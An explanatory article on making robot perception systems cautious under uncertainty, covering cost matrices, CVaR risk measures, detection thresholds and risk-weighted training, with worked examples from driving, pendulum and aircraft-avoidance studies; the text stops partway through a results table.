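# Training robots to act cautiously when their perception is uncertain: methods, evidence and costs

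## Why an accurate perception model can still be dangerous

Robots that move among people, such as delivery robots and self-driving cars, depend on a perception model, a learned component that turns data from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) or other sensors into statements about the world, such as "person, 12 metres ahead". Every perception model makes errors, some of which only delay the robot by a few seconds while others injure people. Researchers have therefore developed ways of training robots to treat dangerous errors as worse than harmless ones, and to slow down, stop or ask a person for help when the perception model's output is uncertain. These methods come mostly from machine learning and control engineering, but they also use a measure of rare large losses from finance and a theory of detection from psychology. A robot that is too cautious, however, stops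 so often for harmless things such as shadows that it can't do its job.

### From sensor to wheels

One example is a small delivery robot that carries groceries along pavements and across roads, and must detect people in its way. Its software runs in stages similar to those that *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes for a delivery drone. The perception model estimates where the robot is and what surrounds it. A prediction module forecasts how nearby people and vehicles will move. A planner picks a path and a speed, and low-level controllers convert the plan into motor commands. Some robots instead use one network that maps camera images straight to actions.

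Suppose a woman steps off the kerb at dusk, 12 metres ahead of a self-driving car. If the perception model detects her, the planner lowers the speed and the controllers brake. Otherwise, even a flawless planner will treat the road as empty and drive into her.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, describe perception and control as two functions. The perception model f estimates the true state from an observation, ŝ = f(o), and the controller g chooses an action based on that estimate, u = g(ŝ). The action changes the true state, which produces the next observation. How much an error matters therefore depends on how the controller responds to it. Their example is a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. When the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push the right way, but an estimate of 0 makes it apply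 no push. Both estimates are wrong by 0.2 radians, so mean squared error, a common training penalty for numerical estimates, scores them equally. Similarly, if a robot on a pavement estimates that a person is two metres nearer than she is, it loses a second or so, but if it estimates that she is two metres farther away, it may not have enough distance left to brake.

### What an average score leaves out

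A perception model can miss a hazard (a false negative) or raise a false alarm about one that is absent or does not matter (a false positive). Accuracy counts both errors equally. Suppose two models each label 1,000 objects and get ten wrong, so both are 99% accurate. One mislabels ten bushes as people, so the robot makes ten unnecessary stops, while the other mislabels ten people as bushes, so the robot may not stop for them.

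Researchers score object detectors on precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the model reports. These scores separate false detections from missed objects but don't reflect how much each error matters. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) raises the same objection to scores that measure how well a predicted box overlaps the true one. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a separate safety score because systems with high precision and recall may still make errors that lead to severe accidents.

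Kaul and colleagues measure each error by its effect on driving. They score a false alarm by the total speed a car would needlessly lose while the phantom object persists, and a missed hazard by the hardest braking that avoiding the object would have required at any moment. They ran three detection systems on two public driving datasets, and between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. Raw error counts were also misleading. On the cars in one dataset, nuScenes, the system CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms caused a third less needless braking because they did not last as long. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, cut the phantoms to 3,440 but missed more cars than either of the other two. Whether that makes it the safest of the three depends on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm.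 The severity figures are rough because the collision check ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed nuScenes cars that scored as critical were off the vehicle's path.

A good service record can also hide a dangerous error. On the evening of 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a junction in Tallinn, apparently against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), the company's robots had successfully crossed that junction more than 4,000 times and had made 11 million deliveries. If this was their only failure there, they crossed correctly more than 99.97% of the time. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports that the company attributed the incident to a perception error, because it was dark, a lit billboard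 stood behind the traffic lights, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. Staff can take over a robot remotely, but they do not constantly watch all of the several thousand robots, the company said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Errors would do less harm if the robot had some warning of them, and the kind of warning possible depends on why the perception model is unsure. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, separate two causes. Sensor noise, which they call aleatoric uncertainty, lies in the observation itself. For example, a distant person covers only a few pixels and a blank wall gives a camera no cue to depth, and more training data cannot restore the missing detail. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty,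 comes from too little relevant training data. To estimate both, they run an image through the network many times, randomly switching off parts of it on each pass. The variation in predictions between passes measures model uncertainty. The network also predicts a noise level on each pass, and the average of these levels measures sensor noise.

A noise estimate alone cannot flag an unfamiliar scene. In one of Kendall and Gal's street images, the network failed to label a footpath. Model uncertainty was high there, but the noise estimate was not. They also cite the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that a high uncertainty reading might have led to a better decision.

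An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model trained on. A robot trained only on daylight images will encounter such inputs every night. Sinha and colleagues note that classifiers are often confidently wrong on them, so the model's confidence may not reveal the problem. They add that the field has no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution", and that a model can also fail when the world hasn't changed, on an input that was always possible but too rare to appear much in training. A pedestrian in a carnival costume might be one.

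More training data of the same kind may remove none of a model's uncertainty, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, even though textbooks describe model uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In Young's example, data can come from two places. At the first, each label is a fair coin flip. At the second, a single hidden coin flip has permanently fixed the label. If all the training examples come from the first place, even a million of them leave the label at the second exactly as uncertain as before, while one look at the second settles it. Young also analyzes a noisier case in which the training data comes from both places. If one example in 100,000 comes from the second, a training set much smaller than 100,000 barely reduces the model's uncertainty. By the same logic, another year of daytime driving may do little to reduce a delivery robot's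 uncertainty at unlit crossings.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contains contradictions and needs replacing. The split is still useful to robot builders because they can address noise (aleatoric uncertainty) with a better sensor or a slower approach, but need different data to address what the model hasn't learned (epistemic uncertainty).

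### Moving a threshold

A perception model usually assigns a score to each possible object, and the robot reacts only when the score passes a threshold. The threshold sets the operating point, the balance between missed hazards and false alarms. Lowering it is the easiest way to make a robot more cautious, but it doesn't make the model better at distinguishing people from bushes.

Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use, separates the ability to tell whether a signal is present from the threshold for reporting one. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain it with two overlapping bell curves, one for the strength of evidence when a signal is present and one for when it is absent. The distance between the peaks measures sensitivity, the ability to discriminate. The threshold is the strength of evidence required to report a signal, and it can sit anywhere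 along the axis. Lowering it increases both correct detections and false alarms. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* describes this trade-off for doctors deciding which patients to refer for possible cancer.

In a hypothetical example, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmless objects centre on 0. The scores of hazards centre on 2 for an ordinary model and on 3 for a better one.

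| Model and threshold | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, threshold 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Ordinary model, threshold 0 | 2% | 50% |
| Better model, threshold 1 | 2% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold on the ordinary model cuts missed hazards from 16% to 2%, and the robot now halts for every other bush. The better model reaches the same 2% with no extra false alarms. Someone who measured only missed hazards could not tell the two improvements apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht make this complaint about studies of human vigilance, where a falling detection rate may mean that observers have become less sensitive or merely more reluctant to report. False alarms distinguish the two, provided there are enough of them to count. (The vocabulary is treacherous here. In signal detection a "conservative" observer is slow to report a signal, while in robotics a conservative robot is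 one that brakes too readily.)

The same doubt applies to the comparison by Kaul and colleagues. They used a score threshold of 0.1 for every detector, but the detectors scale their scores differently. BEVFusion may have reported few phantom objects and missed many real ones partly because that threshold was stricter for it.

If the score is a trustworthy probability, the threshold for braking should depend on the relative harm of braking needlessly and braking too late. Needless braking can cause accidents, but software that suppresses false alarms may brake too late for a real person, as in the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018.

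### Mean, worst case and tail

Costs also vary from run to run, but training needs a single number to minimise. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) imagine a certification agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the damage. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, which is the average over all outcomes. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that, on average, the car does not crash. The most cautious agency would ask for the worst possible cost, but a car "would never leave the garage" if its goal were never to crash.

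Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes. It equals the mean at q = 1 and rises towards the worst case as q shrinks. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 runs, of which 90 have a cost of 0, eight have a cost of 10 and two have a cost of 100. The mean is 280 / 100 = 2.8, and the worst case is 100. The worst tenth consists of the two runs at 100 and the eight at 10, so CVaR at q = 0.1 is (200 + 80) / 10 = 28.

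The choice of measure can change which robot looks best. Compare the robot above with a slower one and with one that stays in the depot:

| Robot | Mean | CVaR, q = 0.1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk: the 100 runs above | 2.8 | 28 | 100 |
| Slow: 99 runs cost 4 in lost time, one costs 100 | 4.96 | 13.6 | 100 |
| Parked: every run costs 30 in undelivered goods | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The brisk robot has the lowest mean cost, the slow one the lowest CVaR, and the parked one the lowest worst-case cost. Majumdar and Pavone propose six conditions for a sensible measure of risk, for instance that a robot whose cost is higher in every outcome can never count as less risky. All three measures meet all six conditions, so the conditions don't determine which measure to use or how large q should be. Someone has to judge how much everyday performance to give up for protection against rare harm. Majumdar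 and Pavone also warn about a popular alternative, which is to cap the probability that the cost exceeds some limit. That probability would not change if the brisk robot's two worst runs had a cost of 1,000 each instead of 100.

To minimise CVaR, an optimiser does not have to find the worst runs first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed for financial portfolios that it equals the smallest value, over all cutoffs t, of a simpler expression:

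$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q = \min_t \left[\, t + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\text{cost} - t,\ 0)\big] \right]$$

For the brisk robot with q = 0.1, a cutoff of t = 0 gives 10 × 2.8 = 28, and no other cutoff gives less.

A common shortcut for calculating CVaR gives the wrong answer in this example. It averages all costs at or above the value at risk, which is the lowest cost that the robot stays within with, say, 90% probability. Here the value at risk is 0 because 90 runs have zero cost, so the shortcut averages every run and returns 2.8. The formula that Corso and colleagues print has this flaw when many runs have the same cost. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) correct it in *Expected Shortfall* by sorting the outcomes and averaging exactly the worst share, which here is the worst 10%.

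Authors also define the parameter in opposite directions. Han and Zhu (2026), whose *RCSP* method steers robots among moving obstacles, use α for the tail fraction, so the 28 above corresponds to α = 0.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev use a confidence level β, commonly 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, so the same 28 corresponds to β = 0.90. Corso and colleagues also use values near 1 for the worst case, though in one sentence they write "worst α-fraction". A reader who mistakes 0.9 for a tail fraction will average the worst 90 runs and get 3.1 instead of 28.

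Training against missed hazards or against CVaR can lower these measures by making the perception model better at finding people. It can also lower them by only shifting the operating point or slowing the robot everywhere, which an engineer could have done by changing a setting. The evidence for each method therefore has to show that the robot avoids more harm at the same speed and the same rate of false alarms.

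## Setting the cost of each kind of error

Before developers can make a robot cautious, they have to decide how much worse one error is than another. They can write their answer as a cost matrix, a table with a row for each thing the robot can conclude, a column for each thing that can be true, and a cost in every cell. A robot that only distinguishes hazards from a clear path needs four cells:

| | Hazard present | Path clear |
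|---|---|---|
| Robot treats a hazard as present | 0 | C_FA |
| Robot treats the path as clear | C_miss | 0 |

Here C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_miss is the cost of a missed hazard, and correct decisions cost nothing.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the perception model gives a probability p that the object ahead is a person. If the robot brakes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is cheaper when

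$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_{miss}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{miss}}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the robot should brake when the probability of a real obstacle is above 50%. If a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, that threshold drops to 1/101, or about 1%, so the robot should brake even for an object that is 98% likely to be a shadow. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 5,000 and 50 give the same threshold as 100 and 1.

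The standard source for this theory in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), although *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces similar reasoning to earlier work on medical decisions. With more than two classes, the rule is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In one public dataset of loan applicants, turning down a bad customer costs 0 and turning down a good one costs 1, although the bank keeps its money either way. The same mistake is easy to make with the matrix above, because a stop takes the same few seconds whether the object is a person or a shadow. If every stop costs 1 and a miss costs 100, the correction barely changes the threshold: the robot should brake when the probability of a person exceeds 1/100 instead of 1/101. But if a miss costs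 only 2, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Why the probabilities must be right

The formula assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the objects it rates at 2% are hazards. Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.5% to 1,000 objects, and 50 of them are people. If missing a person is set to cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary stop, the robot drives on in all 1,000 cases, at a total cost of 5,000, whereas stopping every time would have cost 950. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same warning about fixed cost thresholds when a model is overconfident, as classifiers often are on unfamiliar inputs. Elkan suggests finding a threshold by experiment when a model ranks objects correctly but its probabilities are too extreme.

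*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (Volk and Singer, 2021) explains that developers can also apply the costs during training, by changing the mix of examples or the objective. Elkan proved that, in theory, keeping one in 100 of the harmless examples makes the usual 50% threshold work like the 1% threshold. But he argued that rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn, and recommended training normally and applying the costs afterwards.

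Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested the advice to train without weights and adjust the probabilities afterwards. They used neural networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1. The average weighted loss, where lower is better, was 0.749 with this method and 0.805 when the weights were used in training. They argue that heavy weights inflate every prediction of pneumonia, so learning to tell the cases apart reduces the loss by less. The final decisions improved less than the probabilities did, and for two other chest conditions the decisions were no better on average. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* instead recommends weighted training, on theoretical grounds. It shows that adjusting the threshold afterwards is no longer optimal if a model cannot represent the true probabilities.

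### Equal costs are also a choice

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, showed how much the matrix can change what a car "sees". They took a network that labels every pixel of a street image and changed only the rule that turns its probabilities into labels. An "altruistic" matrix put the highest costs on overlooking other road users, especially people. An "egoistic" one considered only the car's passengers, for whom hitting a building is a greater danger than hitting a pedestrian. The third matrix gave every confusion the same cost. For pixels showing people, the results were:

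| Costs | Precision, road area | Recall, road area | Precision, pavement area | Recall, pavement area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 41.1% | 99.8% | 39.4% | 99.9% |
| Equal | 89.9% | 95.0% | 88.4% | 93.9% |
| Egoistic | 93.9% | 70.1% | 95.1% | 54.8% |

In the road area, the altruistic rule cut the share of missed person pixels from 5% to 0.2%, but nearly 60% of the pixels it labelled as people were something else. The egoistic rule missed 30% of person pixels in the road area and 45% in the pavement area. These figures are shares of pixels, so they don't measure how many whole people the network missed. When all errors were weighted equally, the missed pixels mostly belonged to people partly hidden behind cars or corners.

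Most networks choose the most probable label, which is what the cost rule does when all costs are equal. Chan and colleagues conclude that a developer who never writes a cost matrix has still chosen one, in which mistaking a pedestrian for road is no worse than mistaking road for a pedestrian. They regard the choice of rule as ethical because some rule is needed to turn the network's probabilities into labels, and different rules put different people at risk. They do not say which matrix is right. A planner could compensate for equal costs by slowing down near objects with uncertain labels, but only if it receives the probabilities as well as the final labels.

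Choosing between models by their average score can hide the assumption that all errors are equally serious. *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation* (2026) compared models for guiding pedestrians, and the model with the best overall score mistook road for pavement more often than another model did.

### Raising the cost until no miss remains

Some developers start from the result they want and raise the cost of a miss until they get it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions*, did this for a simulated two-link robot arm reaching past stacked cargo. A small network learned from 5,792 labelled positions where the tip of the arm must not go. They held the cost of calling a safe position unsafe at 1 and raised the cost of the opposite error:

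| Cost of calling an unsafe sample safe | Unsafe samples called safe | Safe samples rejected | Extra rejections compared with cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 157 | 75 |
| 5 | 1 | 314 | 232 |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 | 305 |
| 8 | 0 | 418 | 336 |
| 10 | 0 | 482 | 400 |

At 6.92 no dangerous error remained, and the network rejected about 9% of the safe samples, up from 2%. Each further gain in safety required more extra rejections per dangerous error removed. Going from 1 to 2 removed 58 dangerous errors and added 75 rejections, while going from 5 to 6.92 removed one and added 73.

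The value 6.92 is a tuning setting, not a measure of harm. If a dangerous error were 6.92 times as bad as a needless rejection, a setting of 2 would have been better. Its 19 dangerous errors and 157 needless rejections would give a weighted total of 19 × 6.92 + 157 = 288, compared with 387 for the setting of 6.92. Preferring 6.92 to 5 makes sense only if a dangerous error is at least 73 times as bad as a needless rejection.

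The count of zero comes from the same samples that trained the network, so it doesn't rule out errors between them. In the simulation, the arm's tip avoided the unsafe region only when Hu and colleagues included the unequal costs. The right setting also changed during the task. The unsafe region suddenly grew on three occasions, and each time the method reset the cost, first to 5.32, then 3.66, then 4.45, to keep every unsafe sample on the unsafe side of the learned boundary and the arm's current position on the safe side.

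### Who sets the numbers

The quickest way to set the costs is to ask experts. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) grades confusions in traffic with plus signs: four for mistaking a pedestrian for background, three for mistaking a vehicle for background, and one for mistaking background for either. Few people would dispute that order, but the threshold formula needs ratios, which plus signs don't provide. Experts can also disagree. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, describe poor reliability as a known problem of expert hazard analysis in several industries. They found that written rules for rating hazards reduced the variation between experts.

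Basing the cost on injury severity ties it to an outcome that people outside the company can check. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 has four severity classes. A sample analysis in Sphinx-Needs' *Demo page details* lists them as running from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or may be). These classes are also only ranks, so someone still has to decide how many light injuries are as bad as one death. A third option is to simulate the whole robot and count the perception errors that end in a crash. This accounts for how the planner reacts, but the costs are only as realistic as the simulator.

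Developers could also ask the public how serious each error is. For *What Should AI See?* (2022), Chan, Dardashti and colleagues had 520 people rate how serious it would be to mistake one thing for another in street images, on a scale from 1 to 1,000,000. They then used the average ratings of different groups as the error costs for a segmentation network. The network overlooked 745 people within a car's braking distance at 50 km/h when all errors had equal costs, and between 534 and 607 with the survey's costs, depending on the group. But precision for people fell from 88.2% to between 85.0% and 86.2%, and a standard score averaged over all classes fell from 90.0% to about 82%.

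The survey also showed that people can easily set costs that work against their intentions. Participants who imagined themselves outside the car rated mistaking a person for road about six times as serious as those who imagined themselves as passengers did. Yet more people were overlooked with their cost matrix (607) than with the passenger group's (534). They had also put higher costs on mistaking other things for people, and only relative costs affect the decision. On average, participants found the task challenging. Chan and colleagues do not recommend for or against using the resulting matrices in cars, but suggest showing participants the consequences of their choices.

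Official ethics rules offer some guidance on these costs but no numbers. The German ethics commission on automated driving says that cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people, which supports unequal costs. It also says that protecting people takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. Chan and colleagues (2019) note that a strict reading might never allow a car to mistake a person for anything else. In the threshold formula, that would mean an infinite cost for a miss and a threshold of zero, so the car would brake for everything. A European Commission expert group wants the wider public to take part in such decisions, but following the majority view in surveys may put vulnerable minorities at a disadvantage.

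### The same error at 50 metres and at 5

All the matrices so far give an error the same cost wherever it happens, but the danger of failing to detect a person depends on her distance and the vehicle's speed. Chan and colleagues assume that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 20.6 metres to stop. If its perception system misses a person 50 metres ahead, it still has about 3.5 seconds to detect her before the car must brake. If the system misses her at 5 metres, the car reaches her in 0.6 seconds and cannot stop in time. At 50 km/h the car needs 46.5 metres to stop, so a miss at 50 metres leaves only a quarter of a second to correct it. A delivery robot moving at walking pace has more than three seconds even at 5 metres.

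No single ratio suits all these cases. Suppose a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm at 50 metres and 1,000 times as bad at 5 metres. The car should then brake if the chance that an object is a person exceeds 33% at 50 metres or 0.1% at 5 metres, so a 10% chance should make it brake only at the shorter distance. If it used 1,000 to 1 at every distance, it would brake for faint shapes far down the road, and if it used 2 to 1, it would drive at the object 5 metres away.

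The danger of an error also depends on where the car is and where the error falls in the image. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that the same rate of perception failures harmed safety more on open road than at intersections in fast driving, and more at intersections in slow driving. In *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) compare three images with five wrong pixels each. Scattered pixels matter least, because one pixel in their example covers less than a centimetre at 50 metres. A cluster is worse, and a cluster in the vehicle's path is worst. A matrix that assigns a cost to each pixel separately gives all three images the same total cost.

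Several researchers take distance into account when testing detectors. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues for judging detectors mainly on people close to the vehicle, and *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each object by how critical it is, based partly on its distance. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety argument for an emergency braking system, sets a separate limit on misses within 50 metres. In the test data, the system missed 249 of 30,731 children in that range, or 0.81%.

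The threshold formula can handle costs that vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of credit card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of that payment. A robot could likewise calculate C_miss for each object, for instance from the braking that Kaul and colleagues derive from distance and closing speed. In testing, the labels give the true distance of a missed object, but on the road the robot has only its own estimate. If it overestimates the distance to a person, it will also underestimate the cost of missing them.

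## Training the perception model to avoid the most harmful errors

Developers can take into account how harmful different errors are when they train the perception model, as well as when they set a threshold, so that the model makes fewer of the most harmful errors. They can change the loss (the penalty that training minimises), give some training examples more weight than others, or collect different examples. Each method requires a measure of how harmful an error is, and the most thorough way to get one is to simulate what the robot does after the error.

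### Pricing an error by its consequences

Corso and colleagues keep the controller fixed and replace the perception model with a rough statistical model of its errors. In a true state s, this error model draws a random error ε, the controller acts on the mistaken state s + ε, and the world moves to its next state. The result is a Markov decision process, a standard description of a series of choices in which what happens next depends only on the current state and choice. The choices here are the perception errors, rather than the robot's actions as they normally would be.

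The developer assigns costs to bad outcomes, such as a fallen pendulum. Suppose the perception model makes error ε now and its later errors follow the error model. The rest of the run could then turn out well or badly, so its cost is a whole distribution and not one number. Corso and colleagues calculate this distribution by working backwards from the end of the run. They define the risk of the error as its CVaR, the average over the worst fraction q:

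$$\rho_q(s,\varepsilon) = \mathrm{CVaR}_q\big[\text{future cost after making error } \varepsilon \text{ in state } s\big]$$

The method uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) because the error model is only a guess at how the network will behave once trained, and a smaller q leaves more margin if that guess is wrong.

The risk can then go into the loss. If s is the true state and ŝ the estimate, the new loss is

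$$L_R(s,\hat{s}) = L(s,\hat{s}) + \lambda\,\rho_q(s,\ \hat{s}-s).$$

Minimising the ordinary loss L reduces all errors. The risk term shifts the remaining error towards the less dangerous side, and λ sets the term's weight. For the pendulum that leans by 0.2 radians, estimates of 0.4 and 0 both have a squared error of 0.04. If their risks were 0.1 and 0.5 (invented figures) and λ were 0.2, their losses would be 0.06 and 0.14, so training would more strongly discourage the more dangerous estimate of 0. In a state where every error carries the same risk, the risk term is constant and has no effect.

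The risk can also guide the choice of training data. Each state gets a weight equal to the gap between the risk of the worst possible error and the risk of no error:

$$w(s) = \max_{\varepsilon}\,\rho_q(s,\varepsilon) - \rho_q(s,0)$$

A pendulum that is already falling too fast to save has a high risk but a weight near zero, because even perfect perception would not prevent the fall. The developer draws states at random, keeps each with a probability proportional to its weight, and produces training images of the ones kept. This requires a simulator or some other way of producing images of chosen states.

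### How long the pendulum stayed up

The pendulum's perception model is a small neural network that estimates the angle and its rate of change from two successive camera images. With perfect estimates the controller never lets the pendulum fall, so every fall results from perception errors. Corso and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 noisy images and counted the steps before the pendulum leaned past 45 degrees, up to a limit of 500 steps, or 25 seconds. It lasted an average of 234 steps when the network was trained with mean squared error and 492 with the risk-sensitive loss. To test the data method, they trained the network on only 50 examples. Examples spread evenly over the possible states gave an average of 152 steps, while examples chosen by weight gave the full 500 in all five training runs.

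These are the best results from five values of q:

| Training | Steps with the new loss | Steps with targeted data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 234 | 152 |
| q = 1 (average cost) | 492 | 334 |
| q = 0.8 | 473 | 500 |
| q = 0.5 | 486 | 404 |
| q = 0.2 | 489 | 438 |
| q = 0.01 (near worst case) | 391 | 273 |

The 492 comes from q = 1, and the most pessimistic setting was the worst of the five for both methods. The experiment therefore supports weighting errors by their consequences, but gives little reason to concentrate on the tail. Extreme pessimism probably backfires because it assumes that everything after the current moment goes as badly as possible, in which case the pendulum falls whatever the network estimates now. All errors then look equally risky, and the risk term stops guiding the training. The averages are also noisy; the 334 in the table, for instance, has a standard error of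 102.

### Spotting another aircraft in time

In the larger test, an aircraft must spot another aircraft with a camera and climb or descend to avoid it. The perception model is YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. Once it detects the other aircraft, the system gets the remaining information by querying that aircraft directly, so the only perception error that matters is failing to detect it. The cost of an encounter is higher when less vertical distance separates the two aircraft as they pass.

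Training can't work directly with the threshold on the detector's confidence score p̂, because a small change in the score usually leaves the decision as it was. Corso and colleagues therefore blend the two risks:

$$\rho = \hat{p}\,\rho(\text{detected}) + (1-\hat{p})\,\rho(\text{missed})$$

If a detection would lower the risk from 140 to 30, each extra 0.1 of confidence lowers the risk term by 11. If the collision is unavoidable, the two risks are equal and extra confidence does not lower the risk term. Data collection gives the highest weights to moments when the aircraft has just enough time to get out of the way.

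They trained three detectors with each method, each on 10,000 images, and measured precision and recall on 1,000 other images. They also ran each detector through 1,000 simulated encounters that, without evasive action, would have ended in a near-collision, with the aircraft within 100 metres of each other horizontally and 50 metres vertically.

| Training | Near-collisions | Precision | Recall |
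|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | baseline | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| New loss | slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Targeted data | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Most of the improvement came from the data. A recall of 0.38 is less alarming than it sounds, because an approaching aircraft appears in many successive images and the detector only has to find it early enough to act.

Corso and colleagues assigned false alarms no collision risk (C_FA = 0 in the risk term), reasoning that they only make flights less efficient. Only the ordinary loss therefore discouraged the detector from reporting aircraft everywhere, but the precision figures suggest that it did not start doing so. If each of the 1,000 images contained one aircraft, the detector trained with both methods found about 390 of them with 104 false alarms, compared with 380 and 107 for the ordinary one. It was hardly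 better at finding aircraft in general yet avoided over a third of the near-collisions, a pattern that lowering the threshold would not have produced. It must therefore have improved where detection mattered.

However, the images all contained an aircraft, so they provide no measure of how often the detector would report one in an empty sky, which is what a camera sees for most of a flight. A needless climb could also take the aircraft towards a third aircraft.

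Some of the 33% improvement may also have come from using training images that looked more like the test, and not from the risk weights. The targeted images showed aircraft on nearly head-on courses at 45 to 55 metres per second, and the test encounters used the same ranges of speed and direction. The ordinary training images showed aircraft facing in any direction.

The method is also hard to extend to a robot on a busy street. The calculation divides the possible states into a grid, which is manageable for two aircraft on straight courses but not for a junction full of people. It also assumes that each estimate depends only on the current state, which rules out perception systems that smooth their estimates over time. Replacing the controller changes the risks, so the developer would have to recalculate them.

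### Covering the near side of an object

*EC-IoU* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the simulator with the rule of thumb that placing an object too far away is more dangerous than placing it too near. Detectors usually draw a box around each object, and researchers score the box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a car four metres long is directly ahead, a predicted box of the right size has an IoU of 0.6 whether it is one metre too near or one metre too far. But the box that is too far leaves the nearest metre of the car uncovered, and a planner may try to use that space.

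Ego-centric IoU, or EC-IoU, gives more weight to the parts of the object nearest the robot. If P is the predicted box and G the true one, both seen from above, then

$$\text{EC-IoU} = \frac{A_w(P\cap G)}{A_w(G) + A(P) - A(P\cap G)}, \qquad w(x,y) = \left(\frac{d_{\text{centre}}}{d(x,y)}\right)^{k}$$

Here A is ordinary area and A_w is area with each point weighted by w. The weight depends on the point's distance d from the robot relative to that of the object's centre. The exponent k, which Liao and colleagues call α, sets how strongly distance affects the weight, and k = 0 gives ordinary IoU. With k = 4, the near end of the car in the example has a weight of 2.44 and the far end 0.48. The box that is too near now scores about 0.72 and the box that is too far about 0.47. At 50 metres the two ends would have weights of 1.18 and 0.85, so the preference for the nearer box is weaker for distant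 objects.

The training loss is 1 − EC-IoU. It is still lowest, at zero, when the predicted box matches the object exactly, so training does not reward a model for placing every object too near.

Liao and colleagues fine-tuned PGD, a camera-only detector, on the public driving dataset KITTI and reported the best of ten runs. Average precision over all classes, a standard accuracy score, was 7.42 with the EC-IoU loss and 7.21 with an ordinary IoU loss. When they matched boxes by EC-IoU instead, the score rose from 7.23 before fine-tuning to 9.36 with the ordinary loss and 10.07 with the EC-IoU loss. Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss, which gives no extra weight to the near side, therefore achieved three quarters of the gain. For pedestrians, the EC-IoU-matched score fell from 5.59 to 5.26. Liao and colleagues suspect that pedestrians were too small and too rare in the data, which had 4,487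 pedestrians and 28,742 cars.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* repeats the test on the larger nuScenes dataset, averages three runs, and gives the comparison models the same amount of extra training. Standard accuracy rose slightly again. PGD's mean average precision went from 46.86% to 47.62%, and the nuScenes detection score of PETR, another camera-based detector, went from 52.07% to 52.52%.

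The same paper then adds the loss to SparseDrive, a network that turns camera images into a planned path and trains its perception and planning parts together. The figures are averages over ten training runs:

| Detection loss | nuScenes detection score | EC-IoU | Collision rate |
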